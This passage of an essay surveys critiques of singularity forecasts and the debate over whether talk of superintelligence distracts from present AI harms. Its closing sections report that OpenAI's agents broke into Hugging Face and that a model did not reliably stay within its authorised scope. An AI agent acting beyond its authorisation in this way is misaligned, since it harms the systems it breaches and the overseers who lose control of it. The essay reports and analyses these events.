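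An expert panel had therefore misjudged its own field's next five years. That is a reason to give its scepticism less weight, but it does not support any particular date, since people who fail to foresee rapid progress may also fail to foresee a halt. The change of mood also did not extend to everything the panel had doubted. Markoff (2016) reported in the New York Times that most AI researchers still discounted an intelligence explosion. This was a journalist's judgement, not a survey finding, but it is compatible with Selman's account, because someone can expect human-level machines fairly soon and still deny that an intelligence explosion would follow.

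Selman found no agreement about what to do. Biologists in 1975 could keep dangerous organisms inside a laboratory. Selman thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but could hardly restrict the face recognition or automated driving that such drones would rely on. He preferred to build safeguards into the systems, either as provable limits on their behaviour or as separate programs that monitor them as they run.

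### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, who founded Microsoft with Bill Gates, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a more detailed case against Kurzweil's date of 2045. Allen and Greaves (2011), in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an essay for *MIT Technology Review*, supposed that a singularity might one day occur but thought it would be a very long time coming. They agreed with Kurzweil that it would require software as well as hardware. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) sets out the three ways in which they thought people might obtain that software:

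1. Scientists could come to understand the brain in detail.
2. Engineers could duplicate a brain without fully understanding it.
3. Engineers could build something equivalent to a brain from scratch.

Allen and Greaves thought each of these unlikely by 2045, largely because of what they called the "complexity brake". The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised the knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Major discoveries about the brain, such as its ability to rewire itself, come at irregular intervals and open up new questions. Duplicating a brain would not avoid the problem, because even a perfect scan is useless to a programmer who does not know how the parts behave, as Jones also argued. They thought the brake also applied to AI research, which seemed to them far from its goal and not improving exponentially.

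AI Impacts objected that Allen and Greaves's essay offered no way to measure how fast AI was progressing or how far it still had to go. Without estimates of both, saying that progress is slow and much work remains does not show that the singularity will not arrive by a given date. Researchers with at least as much expertise disagreed with Allen and Greaves on both points. The criticism applies equally to anyone who was sure that the singularity would arrive on time.

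Kurzweil (2011) replied within days in the same magazine with *Kurzweil Responds*. He complained that Allen had adapted the title of his 2005 book but apparently not read the book, since the only work by Kurzweil that Allen cited was from 2001. He said he had written the book to answer critics who thought that Moore's law would end, that software was not keeping up or that the brain was too complicated. The complaint about scholarship seems fair. But a critic may know Kurzweil's reply to an objection and still think the objection stands, as Jones did after checking the sources for Kurzweil's nanorobots.

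Lincoln Cannon, the Mormon transhumanist who had argued with Carrico, replied in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011) that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand. This answers the first route but only partly answers the second, because a simulation still needs rules for its parts. Crude rules were enough for the feeding reflex in the fly-brain model, but nobody has shown they would be enough for a person.

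Cannon's point has turned out to be strongest on the third route, where he did not apply it. Engineers who build a language model choose its general design, its training data and the measure of success. Training then adjusts billions of numbers, and the engineers cannot explain in any detail how the finished model does most of what it does. They have built machines that converse, program and prove theorems without the theory of intelligence that Allen and Greaves thought they would need first. The brake may well be slowing neuroscience, and it may be slowing research into how these models work, but engineers have been able to build the models without that understanding.

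### Walsh's six arguments

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, thought his colleagues had neglected the singularity because it had become associated with life extension and transhumanism. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016), he left those subjects aside. He predicted that machines would exceed human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, or by 2046 to 2056, hardly later than Kurzweil's date for the singularity. He denied only that their intelligence would then grow exponentially, and he gave six arguments against this.

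Walsh adapted his first argument, the fast-thinking dog, from Vinge. A dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess, and Walsh argued that faster chips likewise will not produce intelligence by themselves. Like Carrico's comparison with abacuses, this refutes only people who expect faster hardware to be enough. The history of deep learning also weakens Walsh's argument, because old methods became far more capable when researchers ran them on faster machines with more data.

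Bostrom and others suppose that human-level intelligence is a tipping point, after which machines will improve rapidly. Walsh asked which human they meant, since people vary, and saw no reason why our own level should be special. The usual answer is that it is special because humans can design AI. Walsh replied that this assumes we are clever enough to design a machine that can start the process, which is the point in dispute. He had already predicted that people would build superhuman machines, which weakens this reply. But he also suggested that even these machines might not be good enough at AI research to set off runaway improvement, and defenders of Good's argument need to answer that.

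Walsh considered his "meta-intelligence" argument, which distinguishes getting better at a task from getting better at learning, one of his strongest. A system that learns to recognise speech gets better at recognising speech, but not at learning, and deep learning had improved only because people had worked hard on it. He wrote that humans also find it much easier to learn a new skill than to become better learners, and that average scores on intelligence tests rose only slowly over the twentieth century. The distinction is real, but a machine could improve learning methods by doing AI research as people do, which is also the answer to Cegłowski's joke about neurosurgery. Claude's share of the work at Anthropic suggests that this has begun, though under human supervision.

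**Diminishing returns.** Walsh observed that AI systems usually improve quickly at first and then stall. As Chalmers had noticed, a machine might improve itself an infinite number of times and still get nowhere much. If each improvement is half as large as the one before, he wrote, the machine never gets beyond twice its original intelligence. Suppose it starts at 1 and the first improvement adds a half:

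1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 2

Each step covers half the remaining distance, so the total approaches 2 and never passes it. This limit depends on the size of the first gain as well as on the halving. If the first gain is g and each later gain is q times the one before, with q below 1, the total approaches 1 + g/(1 − q). This equals 2 only when g = 1 − q, as it does when both are a half.

| Gains, starting from an intelligence of 1 | After 5 generations | After 20 generations | Ceiling |
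|---|---|---|---|
| First gain 0.5, each half the last | 1.97 | 2.00 | 2 |
| First gain 1, each half the last | 2.94 | 3.00 | 3 |
| First gain 0.5, each nine-tenths of the last | 3.05 | 5.39 | 6 |
| Gains of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on | 2.45 | 3.65 | None |

In the last row, the gains keep shrinking but their total has no ceiling, although the machine would need more than 12,000 generations to reach 10. Diminishing returns alone therefore do not show that intelligence will stop growing, or where. Walsh's example proves only that a machine could improve itself endlessly and still achieve a modest result, and he claimed no more than that. To make a forecast from it, he would have needed evidence that real gains shrink by at least half with each generation. He also cited the complexity brake as a possible cause of diminishing returns.

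**Limits of intelligence.** No machine can send a signal faster than light, and Walsh thought there might be less obvious limits too. His example was Dunbar's number, which comes from a link between the size of primates' brains and the size of their social groups, and suggests that a person can maintain between 100 and 250 stable relationships. Intelligence might have a similar ceiling. He conceded that there is no reason to place it near the human level or far above it, so the possibility of a ceiling leaves forecasters uncertain but gives them no reason to expect less than before.

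**Computational complexity.** The work needed to solve some problems grows so fast with their size that no increase in computer speed helps much. A delivery company looking for the shortest route through 20 towns by trying every possible order would have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders to check. A computer a thousand times faster could manage only 22 towns in the same time. There are also problems that no ordinary computer can solve at any speed. Walsh granted that AI programs usually look for good answers rather than perfect ones, but added that for some problems even a good approximation is out of reach. These limits apply to humans too, so a machine could surpass everyone alive in science or strategy without ever finding the shortest route through 200 towns.

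The arguments vary in quality, and the last two are compatible with nearly any forecast. The third and fourth matter most because they directly concern the return on intelligence, which researchers may be able to measure. Walsh thought even a slow advance could do harm. He expected machines short of superintelligence to change work and war, and thought people should start planning for this immediately.

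### Two kinds of objection

The table compares these technical objections with the moral and political ones that occupied most of the other critics.

| | Technical objections | Moral and political objections |
|---|---|---|
| Typical examples | Brooks, Allen and Greaves, Walsh | Carrico, Rubin, Nordmann on trust |
| Question | Will machines run away from us, and when? | Who benefits from the forecast, what does belief in it do, and would the outcome be good? |
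| Evidence | What programs can do, how fast they improve, theories of the brain and of computation | Speeches, books, funding decisions, the history of ideas, arguments about value |
| What would refute it | Machines that make AI research faster and faster | Proof that the belief changes nothing, or a good reason for people to welcome being replaced |
| Remedy | Research on definitions, safeguards and verification | Public debate about ends, and about the technologies people already use |

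The two columns fit the objections better than the people who made them. Lanier is a computer scientist and Jones a physicist, yet both worried about the forecast's effect on human judgement or public decisions. Nordmann, a philosopher, made a factual claim about the pace of invention. Eric Hahn, an entrepreneur and former Netscape executive, said in the *Spectrum* issue that machine intelligence paled beside what people could do for the health and education of the human intelligences already on the planet. The AAAI panel discussed programs that appear to care about their users but have no feelings, a subject close to Lanier's concerns.

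Several technical critics also thought about intelligence much as the humanists did. Hawkins tied it to experience, and Brooks had learned from his robotic insects to couple AI systems to bodies. Carrico complained that AI's champions forgot the social and bodily sides of intelligence, and Cegłowski argued that a mind depends on the civilisation around it. Carrico concluded that the programme was confused, whereas Brooks and Hawkins concluded that engineers should give their machines bodies, or better training, and founded companies to do it.

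The AAAI panel and Carrico disagreed more sharply about remedies. The panel wanted scientists to educate the public about how unlikely the radical outcomes were. Carrico, following Arendt, thought that scientists had no special authority over what a society should hope for or fear. Experts can fairly claim to know more than other citizens about whether a program will work, but the panel's record on that question was poor, which makes Carrico's view more attractive.

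### Which forecasts have lasted

Later systems have overcome several of the obstacles that the technical critics named. Of Brooks's four abilities, machines have clearly achieved the language of a four-year-old and have largely achieved the recognition of ordinary objects in pictures. Koch and Tononi proposed in 2008 that a conscious machine should be able to look at a picture and describe concisely what was happening in it, and they wrote that no program came close. Many programs now do this, though hardly anyone takes it as proof that they are conscious. Selman's slides included a sentence from Oren Etzioni, who had sat on the AAAI panel, about a large ball that crashed right through a table because it was made of Styrofoam. A program had to work out whether "it" meant the ball or the table. Current language models usually get such sentences right.

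Brooks's objection about dexterity has held up better. Robots can do much more with their hands than they could in 2008, but mostly in tasks they were trained for, whereas a six-year-old can pick up almost any toy she has never seen. Whether a language model has the social understanding of an eight-year-old depends on whether correct answers about what people feel are enough to show it. It is too early to judge Brooks's suspicion that nobody would have a true artificial general intelligence before 2030. His later estimate of centuries looks much harder to defend, as does Hofstadter's, because both rested partly on difficulties that have since been overcome.

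If METR's measurements are roughly right, Allen and Greaves were wrong to think that AI research was unlikely to improve fast. They may still be right about 2045, and they were right that a detailed understanding of the brain would not arrive quickly. Walsh's remark that only people had improved learning algorithms was accurate in 2016 but now needs qualification. His main claim has held so far, since Epoch AI's index shows rapid but steady progress and no runaway, though people still direct most of the research.

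The moral objections do not depend on these results. If progress in AI doubled its pace and Walsh turned out to be wrong, Rubin would still deny that people gain anything by being replaced, and would have more reason to say so. If progress stopped, Lanier's borrowers would still take out loans to satisfy a program that nobody expected to become a person. Some of these objections do include factual claims, for example that hopes of uploading distort research budgets, or that talk of superintelligence makes people less attentive to present harms. Testing those claims requires studying budgets, newspapers and laws rather than the machines' scores.

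## Whether talk of superintelligence does social harm

The best known of these factual claims, the distraction claim, is that talk of future superintelligence draws attention and money away from harms that technology does now. Critics also said that such talk protects the companies and rich individuals who promote it. Carrico made both complaints in defence of democracy, and Lanier argued that the myth of AI hides the people whose work the machines depend on. Neither explained step by step how a forecast could displace other concerns.

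### Nordmann's "if" and "then"

Nordmann (2007) had offered such an explanation a year before his article on acceleration. In *If and Then*, a paper on the ethics of nanotechnology and human enhancement, he noticed that many arguments in the field begin with a conditional. If scientists could extend life indefinitely, for example, people would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was murder. This is reasonable to say about an imaginary situation, but it easily turns into the accusation that anyone who doubts the research today is an accomplice to murder, and by then nobody is asking whether the treatment is possible.

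Nordmann found the same slide in writers who were not enthusiasts. The Guardian reported a prediction that within thirty years people would live to 110 and routinely use brain implants. The newspaper assured readers that this was not far-fetched, because it was the most conservative of the scenarios under discussion. Nordmann complained that the assessment drew on no brain scientists or medical researchers.

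Nordmann called ethical concern "a scarce resource" that people should not squander on incredible futures while actual developments need their attention. Richard Jones described this as a point about opportunity cost in *Against nanoethics*, published on Soft Machines. Nordmann blamed both opponents and supporters of enhancement.

One of Nordmann's examples was Bostrom's argument about AI. Bostrom had written that assuming AI was impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite, and concluded that it was important to consider the possibility of intelligent machines within fifty years. Nordmann thought this reversed the burden of proof. People who warn of global warming have to show that it is happening, whereas Bostrom relied on the lack of proof that AI could not happen. Nordmann compared him to creationists, who demand equal treatment because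 biologists cannot prove evolution absolutely.

Nordmann was right that ignorance does not make two outcomes equally likely. But Bostrom's conclusion does not require equal odds, because even a one-in-ten chance of such machines would be worth considering. Nordmann's example is also weaker now, because twenty of Bostrom's fifty years have passed and it no longer seems incredible that people might build human-level AI in the remaining thirty.

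A defender of speculative ethics can also appeal to expected losses. Suppose a technology has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. The expected loss is 8 million lives, so a research programme that reduced the risk by a hundredth would save 80,000 lives on average. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected loss is eight lives, and the same programme would save less than a tenth of a life. The programme's expected benefit depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody had good evidence for in 2007. That supports Nordmann's demand for evidence, but people who ignore the danger are also assuming a probability, one very close to zero.

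Nordmann held up climate change as a model because the public and politicians first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it. He remarked that nobody was calling for an ethics of life under water. Some governments have since begun to plan for living with the effects. In 2023, for example, Australia and Tuvalu signed a treaty that lets Tuvaluans move to Australia as the sea rises. It can therefore be sensible to plan for a possible future if there is good enough evidence that it will happen.

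He advised ethicists to study what already exists, such as researchers' promises and funders' choices, or to wait for a particular problem to appear. Ethicists of nanotechnology had waited, and eventually scientists asked whether nanoparticles were toxic. Waiting would fail in a hard takeoff, as would Carrico's advice to leave superintelligence to piecemeal struggles. Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology, proposed a compromise. He thought speculation had a place if speculators made clear what kind of knowledge they had, but he wanted to call it exploratory philosophy, because it could never be applied ethics.

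### Crawford on the harms already here

In June 2016, Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, applied the distraction claim to superintelligence in the New York Times essay *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem*. She wrote that warnings from Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences. She called this "hand-wringing" a distraction from the discrimination that engineers were building into ordinary software. For example, a face-recognition system trained mostly on photographs of white people has more trouble recognizing other faces.

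Her most serious example in the same New York Times essay was a study by the news organisation ProPublica of software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. The software was twice as likely to wrongly label black defendants as high risk, and twice as likely to wrongly label white defendants as low risk. Judges could not find out why because the company kept its formulas secret.

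The company replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Researchers then proved that when two groups are rearrested at different rates, an imperfect score cannot generally satisfy both the company's standard of fairness and ProPublica's, so somebody has to choose between them. The case shows that even a present harm can take much expert work to understand, which is why it matters how experts spend their time.

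Crawford also observed, in a passage that Boing Boing reproduced, that the loudest voices on superintelligence belonged to affluent white men, for whom the biggest threat might be a machine above them in the food chain. For people who already faced bias, she wrote, "the threats are here". This difference in circumstances may explain why some people notice one danger before another, but it is not evidence about the size of either danger.

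*There is a blind spot in AI research* (Crawford and Calo, 2016), published in *Nature* in October, argued that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. This claim is narrower than one about distracting the public, and easier to believe, since a researcher who spends a year on one problem cannot spend it on another. But the two kinds of work might attract different people. Many of those who worried about superintelligence came from philosophy or mathematics and might not have studied sentencing software otherwise.

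Donors funded work on nearer problems as well as on superintelligence. Musk gave 10 million dollars in 2015 for research on keeping AI beneficial. In 2017 a group of foundations and technology investors announced a 27-million-dollar fund for the ethics and governance of AI, concerned mostly with nearer problems. That year Crawford also co-founded an institute at New York University to study AI's social effects. Interest in one subject may even have helped the other, though two grants are too little evidence to show that.

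### Testing the distraction claim

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) presents the distraction claim as a causal argument in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and the hype then distracts people from present harms. The argument requires both steps, and either could fail. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 may have caused the investment and the fear separately, and more interest in AI could lead people to pay more attention to all its harms.

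In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the part of the argument that concerns public opinion. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose hypotheses to fit the results. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then reported their concerns.

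People were much more worried about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, than about extinction. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about it but no less worried about present harms. Hoes concluded, in a statement from the University of Zurich, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones. A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, welcomed the result and pointed out that Hoes had called the fear of extinction "sci-fi doom", so she was hardly biased in favour of the people who held it.

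The result is strong evidence against the idea that frightening headlines push other worries out of people's minds, but we can infer much less from it about budgets. Someone answering a survey can become more worried about extinction without becoming less worried about bias, because concern has no fixed total. But a foundation with 10 million dollars to spend can give more to one subject only by giving less to another, and a parliamentary committee with twenty days for hearings has to divide its time in the same way. Researchers could bring the experiment closer to these cases by asking participants to divide a fixed sum among several problems, but they would still be studying members of the public, who do not award grants or draft laws. The experiment also tested the effect of only a few headlines, so it cannot show what happens after years of coverage.

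In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argued that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting political action, and reported that concern rose when messages mentioned jobs, relationships or mental health. The researchers work for advocacy and campaigning organisations that want the public to act, so they have a practical interest in what persuades people. If they are right, people who fear superintelligence also have a reason to talk about present harms.

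Evidence about institutions is thinner and more mixed. In 2023 the question of extinction reached the White House and Downing Street, and the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. A *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* criticises, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" because AI was already causing harm. A House of Lords committee then called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from problems such as cyber attacks and disinformation. So at least some lawmakers knew of the danger of distraction and were trying to avoid it.

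The laws themselves do not show a simple exchange of one concern for the other:

- Two days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden signed an executive order, which his successor later revoked. It required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests, and also dealt with discrimination and workers' rights.
- The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021 with rules for hiring, credit and policing. Legislators added duties for the most powerful general models before they passed it in 2024, and kept the original rules.
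- In 2024 Colorado passed a law against discrimination by algorithms, while California's governor vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophes. California and New York passed laws on the most powerful models the following year.

The EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission proposed a delay on the grounds that technical standards were late and businesses needed lighter burdens. Commercial pressure is a more obvious explanation for the delay than fear of superintelligence. But a list of laws cannot show what governments would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction, and there is no country where that happened to use as a comparison.

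*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, likewise considers the institutional question open. It sets the Zurich experiments against work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. For her doctoral thesis, *Implications of Transhumanist Future Visions on Present-Day Social and Technological Innovation* (2025), Jeffrey interviewed transhumanists about how their expectations influence investment, and engineers and scientists about whether such visions affect their work. She concluded that visions of the future are not neutral, because people invest money and effort in bringing them about. This supports the claim that the forecast moves resources, but it does not show that those resources would otherwise have gone to people harmed by present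 technology.

Some critics think both sides define harm too narrowly. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither the fear of extinction nor the usual list of immediate harms describes the situation of poorer countries well. Its example is misinformation in Kenya, which did damage before language models existed. A government that ignores superintelligence could still overlook many people harmed by technology.

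### Chiang on companies and their fears

The American science-fiction writer Ted Chiang thought the fear of superintelligence revealed more about the technology industry than about machines. His 2017 BuzzFeed essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* begins with Musk's example of a strawberry-picking machine that keeps improving itself until it destroys civilisation and covers the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang observed that companies already behave like this when they try to grow exponentially, destroy their competitors and ignore the damage. When Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, for instance, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings.

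Chiang thought the imaginary machine lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether one is doing the right thing. He found it odd that a machine cleverer than any human could not do this when most adults can. The people who run companies can do it too, but capitalism does not reward them for it. He concluded that the industry had unconsciously created "a devil in their own image".

Chiang rejected the suspicion that companies deliberately spread fear of superintelligence to distract people from how they make money. If they did, he reasoned, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook would be issuing the loudest warnings, but Zuckerberg was complacent about AI. Chiang thought the fears were "probably genuine" and that people neglected regulation because designing a friendly AI is more fun to think about. On this account, talk of superintelligence can distract people from regulation without anyone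 being dishonest.

In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied that a resemblance between companies and dangerous machines is no reason to think the machines will not exist. Fusion power stations resemble stars, but nobody concludes that engineers will never build one. He also thought anyone could invent a story that attributes any belief to projection. For example, physicists might believe in black holes because famous physicists help science departments take money that should go to the humanities. The fear did not start in Silicon Valley, since Bostrom was at Oxford and philosophers and scientists had taken up the idea before the billionaires did.

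Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, because Chiang was mainly writing about capitalism. That is true of most of the essay, but Chiang also said that the fears need not reflect a real threat, and his argument for this is weak. His own comparison counts against it, because if companies full of people capable of insight still pursue profit without restraint, a machine might also be able to question its goal and carry on regardless. One commenter drew the more useful conclusion that people who fear a self-improving machine have a reason to care about how governments regulate companies, since profit-seeking companies are the most likely to build one.

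Thomas makes a related argument about transhumanism as a whole. He regards it as a reflection of advanced capitalism and thinks it has growing connections to power. In his view, transhumanism and capitalism both treat people and things as means to be made more efficient. This argument doesn't depend on whether the forecast is true, which makes it stronger.

### The TESCREAL bundle

By the 2020s critics were attacking a larger group of beliefs. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had worked on bias at Google, and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former supporter of some of these beliefs, published *The TESCREAL Bundle* in 2024. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Rationalism here means the community around Yudkowsky's writings on clear thinking. Effective altruists try to do the most good they can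 with their money and careers, and longtermists give great moral weight to people who may live in the distant future.

Gebru and Torres argued that the project of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) grew out of these ideologies, and that they have roots in the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. The connection is real in some cases, such as that of the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" and was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres also claimed that discriminatory attitudes had survived in the movement, and that its members used the language of safety and benefit to humanity to escape responsibility for systems that harm marginalised people and concentrate power.

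The history cannot show whether anyone now in the bundle holds eugenicist views. Its members also want opposite things. Some run companies trying to build superhuman AI, while Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled their 2025 book on the subject *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Knowing that someone belongs to the bundle therefore reveals little about which policies they support.

Gebru and Torres also argued, on grounds that do not depend on ancestry, that nobody can properly test the safety of a system that is supposed to do everything. Engineers test a bridge against the loads it is supposed to bear, but such a system has no equivalent specification. Gebru and Torres urged researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead. Companies can test a general system for particular dangers, such as whether it will help someone make a weapon, but they cannot list every use in advance. People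 who fear superintelligence often make much the same argument, and many of them would accept the remedy.

Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, criticised the academic study of existential risk on similar grounds. Grba objected to Bostrom's definition of such a risk, which includes failure to reach technological maturity as well as extinction. That definition would put a fair and sustainable society that stopped developing new technology in the same category as a nuclear holocaust. This is a serious objection to a particular theory of value, but not to the fear of extinction itself, which someone can share without wanting humanity to colonise the galaxy.

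### Becker and Ćirković

Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in physics, brought many of these criticisms together in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He thinks hopes of superintelligence and space settlement are fantasies that suit the billionaires who fund them. He also thinks most of humanity's greatest problems are social and need social solutions, so more technology or "intelligence" is unlikely to solve them.

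The Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026) attacked Becker's book in *The penalty of Adams*, a review for the *Journal of Posthuman Studies*, mainly on the ground that Becker contradicts himself. He argued that a person who thinks superintelligence is impossible cannot also demand regulation to stop companies from developing it, just as someone who does not believe in vampires cannot sensibly buy insurance against them. He saw the same contradiction in the claims that people will never settle space and that trying to do so will drain money from better causes.

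But an impossible project can still do harm. Alchemists never made gold, but some of them poisoned themselves with mercury, and an investor can lose everything on a perpetual-motion machine. A government could therefore regulate companies that pursue superintelligence to limit their electricity use or to stop them from selling faulty products along the way. Ćirković's objection would succeed only if Becker wanted the rules because he feared the superintelligence itself.

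Ćirković made a stronger point when he applied the argument about funders to Becker himself. Becker had written of Silicon Valley's "kept futurists", yet a few pages later he acknowledged a grant from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which an industrialist had created with his fortune. Sloan died in 1966, whereas a living investor has a stake in forecasts about his own company. Still, if rich donors do not discredit Becker's arguments, they do not discredit Bostrom's either. Slate Star Codex had already argued that scandals in Hollywood are not evidence against climate change, even though many Hollywood celebrities warn about it.

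Ćirković did not keep to this standard himself. He blamed Becker's views on Californian ideology, and he mocked a sociologist he regarded as Becker's ally for the title of one of the sociologist's courses. He also agreed with the critics about one kind of harm. Although he defended the study of existential risk, he called the belief that AI will exterminate people "unsupported nonsense" and a dangerous case of crying wolf. He argued that new forms of life need not eliminate older ones, since bacteria still flourish billions of years after more complex cells appeared. But many other species have disappeared since humans arrived, and it is not obvious whether people would fare like those species or like bacteria.

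### When the laboratories ask to slow down

In 2017 Chiang could cite the head of a large technology company who was not worried. By 2026 some of the most prominent warnings came from the companies building the most powerful systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* that September. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match that commitment. A few days earlier, OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules.

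OpenAI may mean its warning. It had paused some of its training in August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and later in September it shelved the release of a new model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, as Reuters reported. Such delays cost money and give rivals time to catch up. If the company only wanted to seem powerful, it could have issued the warning and released the model.

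Crawford's and Becker's arguments lead to a more suspicious reading. A warning that a product might be too powerful also advertises it, and in the same month Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least 30 billion dollars from investors. The largest companies could afford evaluators and reporting rules more easily than new competitors could, and an agreed pace would suit whoever is already ahead. In February, Anthropic had also weakened its promise to pause development. According to Semafor, it would no longer stop for lack of safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

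Chiang's reason for dismissing the idea of a ploy therefore no longer applies to these companies, although it still applies to Zuckerberg, who suggested that the industry did not need to slow down. The two readings are compatible, since an executive can be sincerely afraid and still prefer rules that suit his company. Outsiders can learn more from the limits a company accepts than from its statements. If the leading companies accepted a binding limit that hurt them more than their rivals, that would be good evidence of sincerity. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September is much weaker evidence, because it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

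The break-in at Hugging Face also makes the distraction claim harder to apply. It was a present harm to a company, and it resembled what people worried about superintelligence had predicted, because software pursued a goal in a way its makers had not authorised. An official investigating it does not have to choose between present and future harms. But a funder still has to choose whether to spend the next grant on controlling such agents or on examining the software that judges use.
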